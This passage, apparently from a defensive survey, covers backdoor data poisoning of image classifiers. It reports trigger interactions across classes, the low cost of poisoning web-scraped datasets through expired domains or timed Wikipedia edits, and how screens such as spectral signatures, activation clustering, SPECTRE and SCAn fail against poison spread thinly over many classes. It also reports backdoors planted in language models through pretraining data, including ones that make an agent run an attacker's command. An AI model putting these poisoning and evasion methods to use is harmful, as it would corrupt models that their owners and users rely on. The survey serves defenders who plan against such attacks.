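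SFIBA poisoned a large share of CIFAR-10, 3% or about 150 images per class. With that many images, a network can learn each trigger from its own class, so the results are weak evidence of how the triggers would interact if there were fewer poisoned images.

*FFCBA*, by some of the same researchers, addresses the same problem in clean-label attacks. Yin and colleagues extended two earlier clean-label attacks, *Narcissus* and COMBAT, to many targets by generating each target's trigger from a different random seed. The extended attacks had average success rates of only 11.1% and 15.3%. The researchers attribute this to the noise varying too much between images of one class and too little between classes.

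In FFCBA, a trained generator makes triggers that are similar within a class, differ between classes, and carry strong features of the class they target. Because of these features, clean images of the target class can reinforce the trigger, which makes it less dependent on poison in other classes. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time at a poison rate of 0.4%, which is 20 images per class on CIFAR-10.

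The need for distinct triggers was clearest in the version of FFCBA that learns each trigger from images of the target class alone. That version's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 64.7% without the part of the generator's training that ties triggers to the right class, and to 82.7% without the part that keeps one class's triggers alike. The other version also learns from images of all the other classes, and it stayed above 95% in both tests. But its triggers also fooled clean networks 27% to 30% of the time on the 100 ImageNet classes, so not all of its success comes from poisoning.

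The evidence for interference in both papers comes mainly from comparing whole attacks, which differ in more than how distinct their triggers are. Neither paper tests whether adding poison to one class weakens the attack on another.

### Several attackers in one dataset

A dataset collected from the web could contain poison from people who don't know about each other. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments with ten existing triggers to see how they interact. They used CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, with total poison rates from 0.2% to 10%.

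At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the triggers largely coexisted, whether they all targeted one class or followed an all-to-all pattern. If ten triggers share that poison equally, each has 500 images. At a 0.2% rate, where each would have only ten, success varied from trigger to trigger. As with the all-to-X attacks, a high poisoning rate hides most of the conflict.

Some triggers could overwrite others, replacing one backdoor with another, at poisoning rates as low as 0.2% or 0.5%. When attackers poisoned the data one after the other, one trigger could also activate another trigger's backdoor.

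Li and colleagues say in one place that the successive attackers stack their triggers on the same images, and in another that they poison separate images. If the triggers appeared together, it would not be surprising for a network to associate either one with the target class. Cross-activation between triggers that never shared an image would be a stronger finding.

If one attacker's poison overwrites another's, removing only the stronger poison from a dataset could let the weaker backdoor work again. That would be a reason to retest the model after each round of cleaning.

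### Which source classes supply the poison

Even with one trigger and one target class, it matters which classes the poisoned images come from. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared poisoned images from a single source class with the same number drawn from all classes except the target. They poisoned 10% of the target class and tested three networks pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 and a dataset of five kinds of flower.

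| Network | Flowers, one source | Flowers, many sources | CIFAR-10, one source | CIFAR-10, many sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 72% | 58% | 97% |
| NasNet | 37% | 71% | 27% | 73% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 13% | 35% | 40% | 85% |

Attacks that drew poison from several classes succeeded more often than single-source attacks in every comparison. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of image that all have the same label. Their triggered test images came from every class except the target, and they describe no separate test for the single-source attack. If they used the same images for both, the single-source attack's 58% success rate on CIFAR-10 means that the backdoor spread well beyond the class that supplied the poison, because success on that class alone would give only about 11%. The clean copies of the poisoned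 images also stayed in the training set, and Clarke and colleagues later found that a trigger spread to new digits under that condition.

The most useful poison may come from classes that resemble the target. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of about 1%. They searched for images that make especially effective poison, partly by keeping those that the network repeatedly learned and then forgot. When the target was "automobile", 19.6% of the selected images were trucks, about twice an even share. When it was "cat", 15.1% were dogs.

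Picking images at random, but with the same mix of classes as the selected images, succeeded 83.9% of the time for the automobile target. This was about the same as the 83.4% for an even mix and well below the 92.2% for the selected images. The pattern was similar for the other nine targets. Lookalike classes contain more of the useful images, but poisoning random images from those classes brings no clear benefit. A defender who checked only the classes most similar to a critical class would miss most of the poison, since about four fifths of the selected images for the automobile target came from classes other than truck.

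The effect spreads less reliably between source classes when the trigger is hard to see. Wei, He and colleagues tested a very faint trigger on ten ImageNet classes at a 1% poison rate in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (2025). With an earlier version of the selection method just described, the attack succeeded 49.5% of the time overall but no more than 30% on several source classes. That version also selected very different numbers of images from each class.

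Wei and colleagues' own method takes an equal number of images from each class. It raised overall attack success to 57.5% and brought every class above 50%. However, it also chooses images by a different score, so balancing the classes can't explain the whole gain. In a separate test with a stronger trigger, balancing alone raised success from 64.5% to 67.3% on the same ten classes, and from 79.9% to 81.9% on a set of facial expressions. With a strong enough trigger, the differences between classes almost disappeared under Wei and colleagues' method, while some remained under the earlier one.

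Averaging an attack's success rate over source classes or targets can therefore hide a vulnerable one. For example, a backdoor that makes a classifier label half of all signs "speed limit" might affect nearly every stop sign but hardly any parking signs.

### Damage that stays near the poison

An availability attack aims to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, without using a trigger. One method adds faint noise to correctly labelled images, so that the network learns the noise instead of the content. If an attacker did this only to the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10, the other eight classes would keep their normal training images, and most of the damage should stay with cats and dogs. The other classes would be affected slightly, because the network would give some other label to the cats it no longer recognises.

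Zhao and Lao (2022), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, describe two ways to aim such an attack at a class. The attacker can make the model misclassify images from one victim class while it stays accurate on the others, or make it assign new images to one chosen class whatever their true class, which harms every class.

A subpopulation attack targets a group smaller than a class, such as stop signs photographed in snow. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker adds mislabelled examples that resemble the chosen group, so the model misclassifies ordinary members of that group. If the group is small, accuracy on the whole class may barely change, and the owner could miss the attack unless they test snowy stop signs separately.

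Damage confined to one class can come from poison stored in another. Images of snowy stop signs labelled "speed limit" endanger drivers approaching stop signs, but they are in the speed-limit folder, like the stickered signs in *BadNets*. Noisy but correctly labelled images are in the folder of the class they harm, so checking that folder could reveal them.

Guarding only the critical classes is therefore easier to justify against correctly labelled poison without a trigger than against a universal backdoor. If the poison is mislabelled, the owner also has to check the classes that a critical class could be confused with.

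### Conditions that change the effect

The table covers both backdoors and attacks without a trigger. "Another class" means another target class unless the row mentions source classes.

| Condition | Effect of the poison on another class | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers share parts that match class features, and the other class has very little poison | Helps | Schneider and colleagues: from almost nothing to over 70% on ImageNet-1K, with patch triggers |
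| The other class already has plenty of its own poison | Adds little | Lin and colleagues: the advantage of linked triggers disappears at 11 samples per class |
| Triggers are random and unrelated, and poison is scarce | Leaves it alone | Schneider and colleagues: no rise with random triggers |
| One trigger has different targets for different source classes | Hinders, most of all when poison is scarce | Wang and colleagues: 87.8% with one target, 43.8% with ten |
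| One trigger has several targets, but similar source classes share one | Hinders less | Wang and colleagues: 73.0% instead of 50.7% with five targets |
| Different triggers have the same place and colour channel | Probably hinders | *SFIBA*: about 90%, compared with over 99% in separate places |
| Triggers are distinct and each has plenty of poison | Mostly leaves it alone | *SFIBA*, and the ten-trigger experiments at a 10% rate |
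| One trigger has one target, and poison comes from many source classes | Helps the attack on other source classes | Truong and colleagues: higher success in all six comparisons |
| The same, but the trigger is very faint | Helps some source classes much less than others | Wei and colleagues: 30% or less on several classes |
| Correctly labelled images of one class carry noise, with no trigger | Should mostly leave it alone | Reasoning from how the attack works |
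| Mislabelled images resemble a small group, with no trigger | Harms that group, which may belong to a different class from the poison's label | Jagielski and colleagues |
| The other class has no poison at all | Unknown | No published test found |

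## Deciding how much poison to plan for

Whether poison in one class helps an attack on another depends largely on how many poisoned samples each class contains. The owner of a training set can't observe that number, so they have to estimate what an attacker could do before choosing a defence. Security engineers call the written estimate a threat model.

### Writing down the threat model

A threat model for a training set should state who can add or change samples, whether they can set labels, how many samples they can reach, and in which classes. A company that trains a road-sign classifier might write the following threat model.

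| Possible attacker | Can they set labels? | How many samples? | Which classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of labelled photographs | Yes | As many as the company buys | Any |
| Buyer of an expired website that the dataset links to | No, but they can swap the image under an existing label | The images at that address | Those already attached to the images |
| Member of the public who uploads photographs for staff to label | No, staff label what they see | The uploads that the company accepts | Any sign they can photograph |
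| Employee with write access | Yes | Up to the whole dataset | Any |

An attacker who buys websites is easy to misjudge. The attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency (2025), uses "label limit" for attackers who can't control labels, and links the term to clean-label attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of threat model.

An attacker who can't change a label can still make it wrong by changing the image. If somebody labelled a photograph "stop" years ago and the company downloads it again today, anyone who has since taken over the site can serve a different picture at that address, and it will still be labelled "stop" in the dataset. The result is an ordinary mislabelled sample, as in a universal backdoor. If staff label the images after the download, the attacker can only use pictures that look like their labels.

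The attacker also has to show the trigger to the finished model. NIST lists backdoors as the only attacks that require control over both training data and test data. The universal backdoor's patch is a grid in a fixed corner of the image, so the attacker would probably need access to the image file or the camera feed, whereas anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. An owner who can rule out such access has less to fear from this trigger.

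Han and colleagues' threat model assumes that the defender does not know the number of poisoned samples, the target, or the type of attack. This is realistic for most owners, so the number of poisoned samples they plan for has to be an assumption. It is safer to base that number on how many samples an attacker could reach than on how many poisoned samples the owner expects to find.

### What an outsider can reach

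*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a dataset an outsider could control. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption or label for each image, and users download the images themselves. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve new images at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because later users see different images from those the maintainers saw.

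They looked up the domains in each dataset, mostly in 2022, and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. The last column below is each dataset's size multiplied by the share of it that $1,000 would buy.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Images for $1,000 (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
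| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

The three face datasets label each image with a person's name, so they are closest to the training set of a classifier. The others have captions. Across all the datasets in the study, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for $1,000, but the figures in its own table run from 0.01% to 0.61%.)

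The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. Carlini and colleagues estimated how many do by buying six domains from each dataset and logging the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

A second route is to edit a public website just before someone copies it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles at known times and processes the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to get into the snapshot even if an editor removes it an hour later. The researchers estimated that this could poison 6.5% of articles in English Wikipedia and from 0.95% to 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below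 these rates. The method mostly threatens text, but any photo collection that the public can edit and that its owner copies on a fixed schedule has the same weakness.

Some datasets have become harder to poison since then. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets published cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A user who discards every image with the wrong hash is protected against later swaps, though not against poison that was there when the maintainer computed the hash. The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids this problem by storing the images themselves, which is possible because they are in the public domain.

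The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance repeats the $60 and $1,000 estimates and still calls both kinds of poisoning viable threats. It recommends hash checks at download and advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it for now.

The most recent measurement concerns text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that model developers use:

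0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, but could do so with automated commenting. The filters removed most of the planted text, so an attacker can alter many more web pages than will reach the training set. The same is probably true of images, but nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for them or repeated the 2022 survey of expired domains.

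### The same shares in a dataset the size of ImageNet-1K

ImageNet-1K was not in the survey, but its 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes make it a useful yardstick for a large labelled dataset.

| Poison rate | Where the rate comes from | Poison count | All in one class of 1,280 | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $60 in any surveyed dataset | 128 | A tenth of the class's size | One sample in every eighth class |
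| 0.05% | $1,000 in LAION-400M | 640 | Half its size | One sample in about two classes out of three |
| 0.12% | $1,000 in Conceptual 12M | About 1,500 | More than its size | One or two per class |
| 0.16% | Lowest rate in the main universal-backdoor test | About 2,000 | More than its size | Two per class |
| 0.61% | $1,000 in FaceScrub | About 7,800 | Six times its size | About eight per class |

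An attacker who can only swap existing images can't put more than 1,280 samples in a class, however large the budget.

At 0.01%, or 128 samples, the main danger is a concentrated attack. Chen and colleagues needed fewer samples than that in a face dataset of about 600,000 images. There are no published results for the universal backdoor or *IU* on ImageNet-1K below 0.16%, so there is no evidence that 128 samples spread over 128 classes would have any effect. From about 0.16% upwards, the owner has to consider both a concentrated attack and one that relies on cross-class transfer.

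### When spreading the poison pays

An attacker who can set labels and knows the target class has little reason to spread the poison across other classes. If they need the model to output "speed limit", each poisoned sample they label "parking" is one fewer in the "speed limit" class, where a few hundred are usually enough. Cross-class transfer becomes useful if the attacker doesn't yet know the target class, if that class is better guarded than the rest, or if somebody else sets the labels.

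Suppose an attacker can place 2,000 samples but will only learn later which of the 1,000 classes to target. Putting 200 samples in each of ten classes gives them a 1% chance of having poisoned the right one. If they instead put two samples with coded patches in every class, the attack works about 80% of the time on average, as it did in the universal-backdoor experiments.

When the critical class is well guarded, even an attacker who knows the target has a reason to put most of the poison in other classes. If a checker catches 90% of the poisoned samples in the critical class, the attacker has to submit about 1,000 to leave 100 there, but only about ten to leave one. One poisoned sample in the critical class was enough for a success rate of around 70% when unguarded classes contained thousands more.

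Schneider and colleagues argue that attackers who poison web data will rarely know exactly which class they need, because people reuse large models for many purposes. That would make a universal backdoor the natural choice for web-scale poisoning. The experiment by Carlini and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because the lists of images and captions are public and an attacker can search them for a target and buy only the domains that match.

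They did this in a local copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they found 1,000 images whose captions contained the class name. The domains hosting all these images could have been bought for at most $1,000 in total. They replaced each set of 1,000 images with copies of one unrelated picture and trained a model on the result. The model assigned six of the ten pictures to the intended class. This attack had no trigger and changed the model's output only for those pictures, but it shows that an attacker who can't edit labels can still concentrate poison under a chosen label.

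However, the ten classes were chosen because enough matching captions were for sale. An attacker with one particular target might not find 1,000 matching captions. In a dataset the size of ImageNet-1K, $1,000 at the Conceptual 12M rate would buy only one or two images per class on average, although a single website, such as a dog breeder's, could hold many images of one class. An attacker who couldn't find enough images for the target class would have to spread the poison across whatever labels were available.

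The argument for universal backdoors is strongest for labelled datasets with many classes and perhaps a million images. It is weaker for collections of hundreds of millions, which contain enough material to attack a common class directly. Schneider and colleagues also let the attacker change both the image and the label of any sample, which gives the attacker more control than someone who buys expired domains would have. The buyer can imitate this by putting each label's trigger on the replacement image, but nobody has tested the attack with the uneven mix of classes that expired domains would provide.

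### Count or rate

A poison rate is convenient for comparing experiments but can mislead planning. If an owner plans for 0.1% poison and then doubles the dataset with clean images, the plan allows for twice as much poison, even though a supplier who could slip in 500 samples before can still slip in only 500. With expired domains, a larger dataset gives the attacker more images, but not at a constant rate. In the survey, $1,000 bought six times as large a share of FaceScrub as of COYO-700M, but less than a thousandth as many images. It is better to estimate how many samples an attacker could poison through each route into the dataset, then convert that count to a rate.

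It is less clear whether a fixed number of poisoned images stays equally dangerous as the dataset grows. Earlier attacks on models trained with 3 million captioned images needed around 0.01% of the data, or 300 images. At the same rate, an attack on LAION-400M would need about 40,000 images, but Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 per target. This suggests that the number needed grows much more slowly than the dataset. The comparison is loose because the earlier attackers could also write the captions, and because the 1,000-image attack succeeded on six of ten targets, which does not establish the minimum number needed.

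For a universal backdoor, a plan should also include the number of poisoned samples per class. When Schneider and colleagues spread the same 12,000 samples over three times as many classes, the attack worked less than half as often.

The most direct evidence for planning by count comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. But the number needed depends on what the attacker wants. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a model run an attacker's command on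 a user's computer, and counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. When they poisoned 0.1% of the text and used ordinary file paths as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in a model with 4 billion weights. When they used a rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005%), it succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

These counts may not carry over to image classifiers. The models in the study by Hu and colleagues saw each document once, while the ResNet-18 in the universal-backdoor experiments trained for up to 90 passes over its images, so it had many more chances to memorise a poisoned one. A poisoned document also gives the model hundreds of words or more to learn to predict, whereas an image has a single label. Finally, the models in the study had to learn only one behaviour, producing gibberish, but a universal backdoor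 has to teach the network a separate output for every class.

The results cast doubt on the common precaution, suggested in the NSA guidance, of adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poison. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, adding clean text to a fixed number of poisoned documents made little difference, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean images can even strengthen a backdoor. A larger dataset is therefore no reason for an owner to plan for fewer poisoned examples.

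For a dataset like ImageNet-1K with ten critical classes, a reasonable plan would include at least three cases:

- 128 poisoned samples, all in one critical class.
- 2,000 samples, two in every class.
- One missed sample in each critical class and 4,500 in the others, close to the conditions in which transfer was strongest.

The owner can then test each defence against all three cases, and use the same counts to judge whether a certificate covers enough poisoned samples to be useful. The plan needs a larger case for any supplier or employee who could add more poisoned samples than these cases cover.

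## Screening each class separately

The oldest screens for poisoned data check a training set one label at a time. Suppose the images labelled "speed limit" are 900 real speed-limit signs and 100 stop signs with a yellow sticker. A network trained on them recognises the real speed-limit signs by their shape and lettering and the stop signs by the sticker. The two groups should therefore have different features, and a defender who can tell them apart can delete the smaller group and retrain.

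Screening each class separately worked well in early tests, where poison often made up a tenth of a class or more. A plan to protect a dataset like ImageNet-1K also has to cover an attacker who puts only one or two poisoned samples in each class.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a screen that researchers still use as a standard comparison. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and then repeats four steps for every label:

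1. Compute the features of each image with that label and subtract the class average.
2. Find the direction in which the centred features vary most, called the top singular direction.
3. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects in a class.

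Finally, the defender trains a new network on the remaining images. The method relies on the poisoned images forming a large enough group, far enough from the clean ones, that the direction of greatest variation runs from one group to the other.

Tran and colleagues tested this screen on CIFAR-10 with small triggers, such as a single coloured pixel, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The screen missed at most seven of the 500. It usually missed ten or fewer of the 250, but in one test it missed 57. Retraining after that test still cut attack success from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The same scoring failed on raw pixels, so the defender has to train a network first.

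### Why a few poisoned images are hard to find

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the two groups can be separated. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of each group's features in any direction. The averages of the two groups are far enough apart if

(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

There is then a cutoff such that less than a fraction ε of the clean images score above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images score below it.

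Taking the square root gives the required distance in standard deviations (σ). With 10% poison, it is √60, or about 8. With two poisoned images among 1,281, roughly the size of an ImageNet-1K class, it is √(6 × 1,281 ÷ 2), or about 62.

| Poisoned images among 1,281 | Where the number comes from | Poisoned share | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | The plan's concentrated attack | 10% | 8 standard deviations |
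| 45 | Each of 100 helping classes in the transfer test | 3.5% | 13 |
| 5 | Universal backdoor with 5,000 samples | 0.39% | 39 |
| 2 | Universal backdoor with 2,000 samples | 0.16% | 62 |
| 1 | A critical class with one missed sample | 0.08% | 88 |

The required distance grows because a few images have little effect on the direction of greatest variation. Along the line between the two averages, the poison adds variance equal to ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance. For groups 8 standard deviations apart, that is 5.8σ² with 10% poison but only 0.1σ² with two images in 1,281. Ordinary differences between clean images, such as a light or dark background, can add as much as ten times that variance, and the screen would then rank the images by background.

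The lemma gives a sufficient condition, so a class that doesn't meet it loses the guarantee, but the screen may still work. For example, the poisoned images could be extreme outliers, or the clean ones could vary very little. The CIFAR-10 experiments probably succeeded without the guarantee. The version of the lemma for a finite number of images requires a squared distance of 10σ² ÷ ε. Even with only 512 features and 10% poison, it also requires tens of thousands of images per class (leaving aside a constant that the paper doesn't specify), but the poisoned classes had at most 5,500.

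A large share of poison in a class doesn't make the poison easier to detect if its features overlap with those of clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of the spectral screen on a class with 100 poisoned images among about 800. The screen marked 135 images as suspicious, but for most pairs of source and target classes, none of them was poisoned.

### Activation clustering

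Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two groups. The defender takes each image's features from the network's last inner layer and compresses them to ten numbers. The defender then runs k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points close to a shared average.

The algorithm returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the smaller one is poison. One clue is its size. In the tests, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split about 85/15. A more reliable check is to train another network without the suspicious group and see how it labels those images. If it classifies most of the suspicious "speed limit" images as stop signs, they are probably poison. The defender can also view the group's images together in a mosaic.

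Clustering still detected poison spread over all classes when each class contained a lot of it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned all ten classes of handwritten digits at 10% each, and clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly.

Dilution is a bigger problem, because k-means can fail to isolate poison that makes up a small share of a class. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the total squared distance between images and their group's average. If the clean features form a bell-shaped cloud, cutting the cloud in half reduces that total more than isolating the poison does, unless the poison is far enough away. By a rough calculation, it has to be about 3 standard deviations away when it makes up 10% of the class, and about 20 when there are two poisoned images in 1,281. Otherwise, the defender gets two groups of mostly clean images.

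Too much poison in a class is also a problem for screening. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports tests of both screens on CIFAR-10 with all the poison in one class. The last column gives the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Poison rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Poison flagged by clustering | Spectral score |
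|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

At the 10% rate the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, but clustering flagged nothing. Tamang had set it to ignore any group larger than 35% of its class, to avoid false alarms. Even with this limit, clustering flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two of five runs on clean data. The spectral score also failed at the 10% rate, probably because two groups of equal size are equally far from the average. An owner might still notice that a class had doubled in size.

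### SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variation often has nothing to do with the poison, so *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first measures how the clean images vary. It picks the class that looks most heavily poisoned, reduces its features to fewer dimensions, and estimates the clean images' average and spread with robust statistics, which a minority of outliers can't shift much.

The next step, whitening, rescales the features so that clean images vary about equally in every direction. If backgrounds made the features vary a lot and stickers only a little, whitening shrinks the variation from backgrounds and enlarges the variation from stickers. The method then scores each image by its distance from the average, with extra weight on directions that still vary unusually, and removes the highest-scoring images up to the same 1.5-times quota.

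Hayase and colleagues compared attack success after each screen on CIFAR-10, with a one-pixel trigger on trucks labelled "deer".

| Poisoned images added to a class of 5,000 | No screen | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older screens made things worse, because they removed clean images and left most of the poison. The clustering column is a little unfair to the original method, since Hayase and colleagues used a simplified version that removed images at random from the suspicious group. The spectral screen also did worse with 250 poisoned images than in the tests by Tran and colleagues, so the number of poisoned images at which it fails depends on the attack.

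With 125 poisoned images, whitening based on a robust estimate of the spread caught 124, while whitening based on an ordinary estimate caught 51. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in a clean-label attack that used only 62, or 1.2% of the class. Two images in 1,281 would be about an eighth of that share.

SPECTRE's main weakness against a universal backdoor is that it cleans only one class. Schneider and colleagues calculate that it could remove at most 0.1% of their poison on ImageNet-1K, or two of 2,000 poisoned samples, because the poison is spread evenly across 1,000 classes. They based this on SPECTRE's design and did not run the defense. A defender could apply the whitening and scoring to every class, but Hayase and colleagues tested them only on the class that their method had picked.

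Work on code models also suggests that the top direction alone can miss sparse poison. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues screened data for models that summarise computer programs in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). At a 1% poison rate, the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the screen used one to three directions, but only 10.8% when it used ten or more. At poison rates of 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better. The best number of directions therefore depends on the poison rate, which the defender doesn't know.

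Le and colleagues tried nine attack scenarios, and the usual screening settings were not the best in six of them. In one of those six, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after screening with the usual settings and 4.3% of the time with the best ones. The share of poison removed was a poor guide to whether the attack would still work (the correlation across all settings was 0.31), so a defender has to retrain the model and test it to know whether a screen has worked.

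### SCAn

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compare each class with the others. Their method, SCAn, treats an image's features as the sum of two parts, one for its class and one for variation such as lighting or angle. It assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class. That is plausible when the classes are all faces or all road signs, because their photos vary in similar ways, but less so when the classes include both dogs and trucks.

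The defender estimates the normal variation from a small set of clean images. For each class, SCAn then measures how much better two groups with that variation fit the features than one group does. It flags a class if this improvement is far above the median for all classes.

SCAn was designed for backdoors that work on only one source class, because these backdoors make poisoned and clean features overlap. With the threshold set to catch 95% of poisoned classes on German traffic signs, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes under such an attack, compared with 0.15% for SCAn.

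The comparison with the median works only if most classes are clean. With a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. To catch attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, it needed a clean set 18% the size of the dataset. For a dataset the size of ImageNet-1K, that would be about 230,000 images.

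Tang and colleagues argue that an attack on more than half of the classes would be noticeable. In their ImageNet test of such an attack, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%. The universal backdoor has since weakened that argument, because it targets all 1,000 classes without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

### The cost of a fixed quota

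The spectral screen removes images from every class, including those without poison. To cover 128 poisoned images in any one class of ImageNet-1K, a defender who follows the 1.5-times rule would remove 192 images from each of the 1,000 classes. That is 192,000 images, or 15% of the training set. If the attacker instead put two poisoned images in every class, at least 190,000 of the removed images would be clean.

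No single quota per class suits both concentrated attacks and attacks spread across classes. A quota of three images per class would remove only 3,000 images in total, but if an attack put 128 poisoned images in one class, the quota would leave at least 125 of them.

SPECTRE discards fewer clean images than the spectral screen because it removes images from only one class. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in tests on CIFAR-10, the spectral screen discarded about 4% to 15% of the clean images, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for SPECTRE.

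### When to screen class by class

The table's last two columns apply these results to two cases from the ImageNet-1K plan. Their entries are mostly inferences, because the main tests of three of the four screens used datasets with ten classes or fewer.

| Screen | Where the poison has to be | 128 poisoned images in one class | Two in every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | In any number of classes, as a sizeable minority of each | Likely to work on simple triggers | No guarantee, and probably ineffective |
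| Activation clustering | In any number of classes, as a sizeable minority of each | Likely to work on simple triggers | Probably splits the clean images |
| SPECTRE | In one class | Most likely to work | Removes at most 0.1% of the poison |
| SCAn | In fewer than half of the classes | Likely to work if the owner has clean images | The median class is poisoned too |

Class-by-class screening is still a sound choice against a concentrated attack, which an attacker who can set labels and knows the target would normally use. It also takes little effort if the owner screens only the critical classes. With a quota of 192 images per class, screening ten classes gives 1,920 images, few enough for someone to check by hand before deleting any.

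Recent studies use the spectral screen as a first step or as a baseline to beat. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data, uses it to pick out suspicious samples for further processing. Against *CatBack* (2025), an attack on models that classify rows of a table, the screen failed in more than 75% of cases.

A single poisoned sample in a critical class will probably get past all four screens, but the poison that supports it in other classes may be easier to find. In the transfer test with 100 helping classes, poison made up about 3.5% of each one. SPECTRE removed almost all the poison from a CIFAR-10 class that was 2.4% poisoned, so applying its scoring to every class might remove much of the supporting poison. The attacker could respond by spreading the same poison over 900 classes, which would make it much harder to find and would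 not weaken the attack.

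## Screening the whole dataset together

If an attacker spreads 2,000 poisoned images evenly over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a class-by-class screen must detect them from only two examples per class. A screen that pools the classes can use all 2,000, provided that the poisoned images have something in common besides their labels. It could also catch a lone poisoned image in a critical class, because that image would resemble the poisoned images in other classes.

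Even with all classes pooled, the 2,000 poisoned images are only 0.16% of the dataset, so a screen that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images would flag about 12,800 of them along with the poison. A pooled screen therefore needs a very reliable sign of poison, and researchers have proposed several.

### Networks often learn poison first

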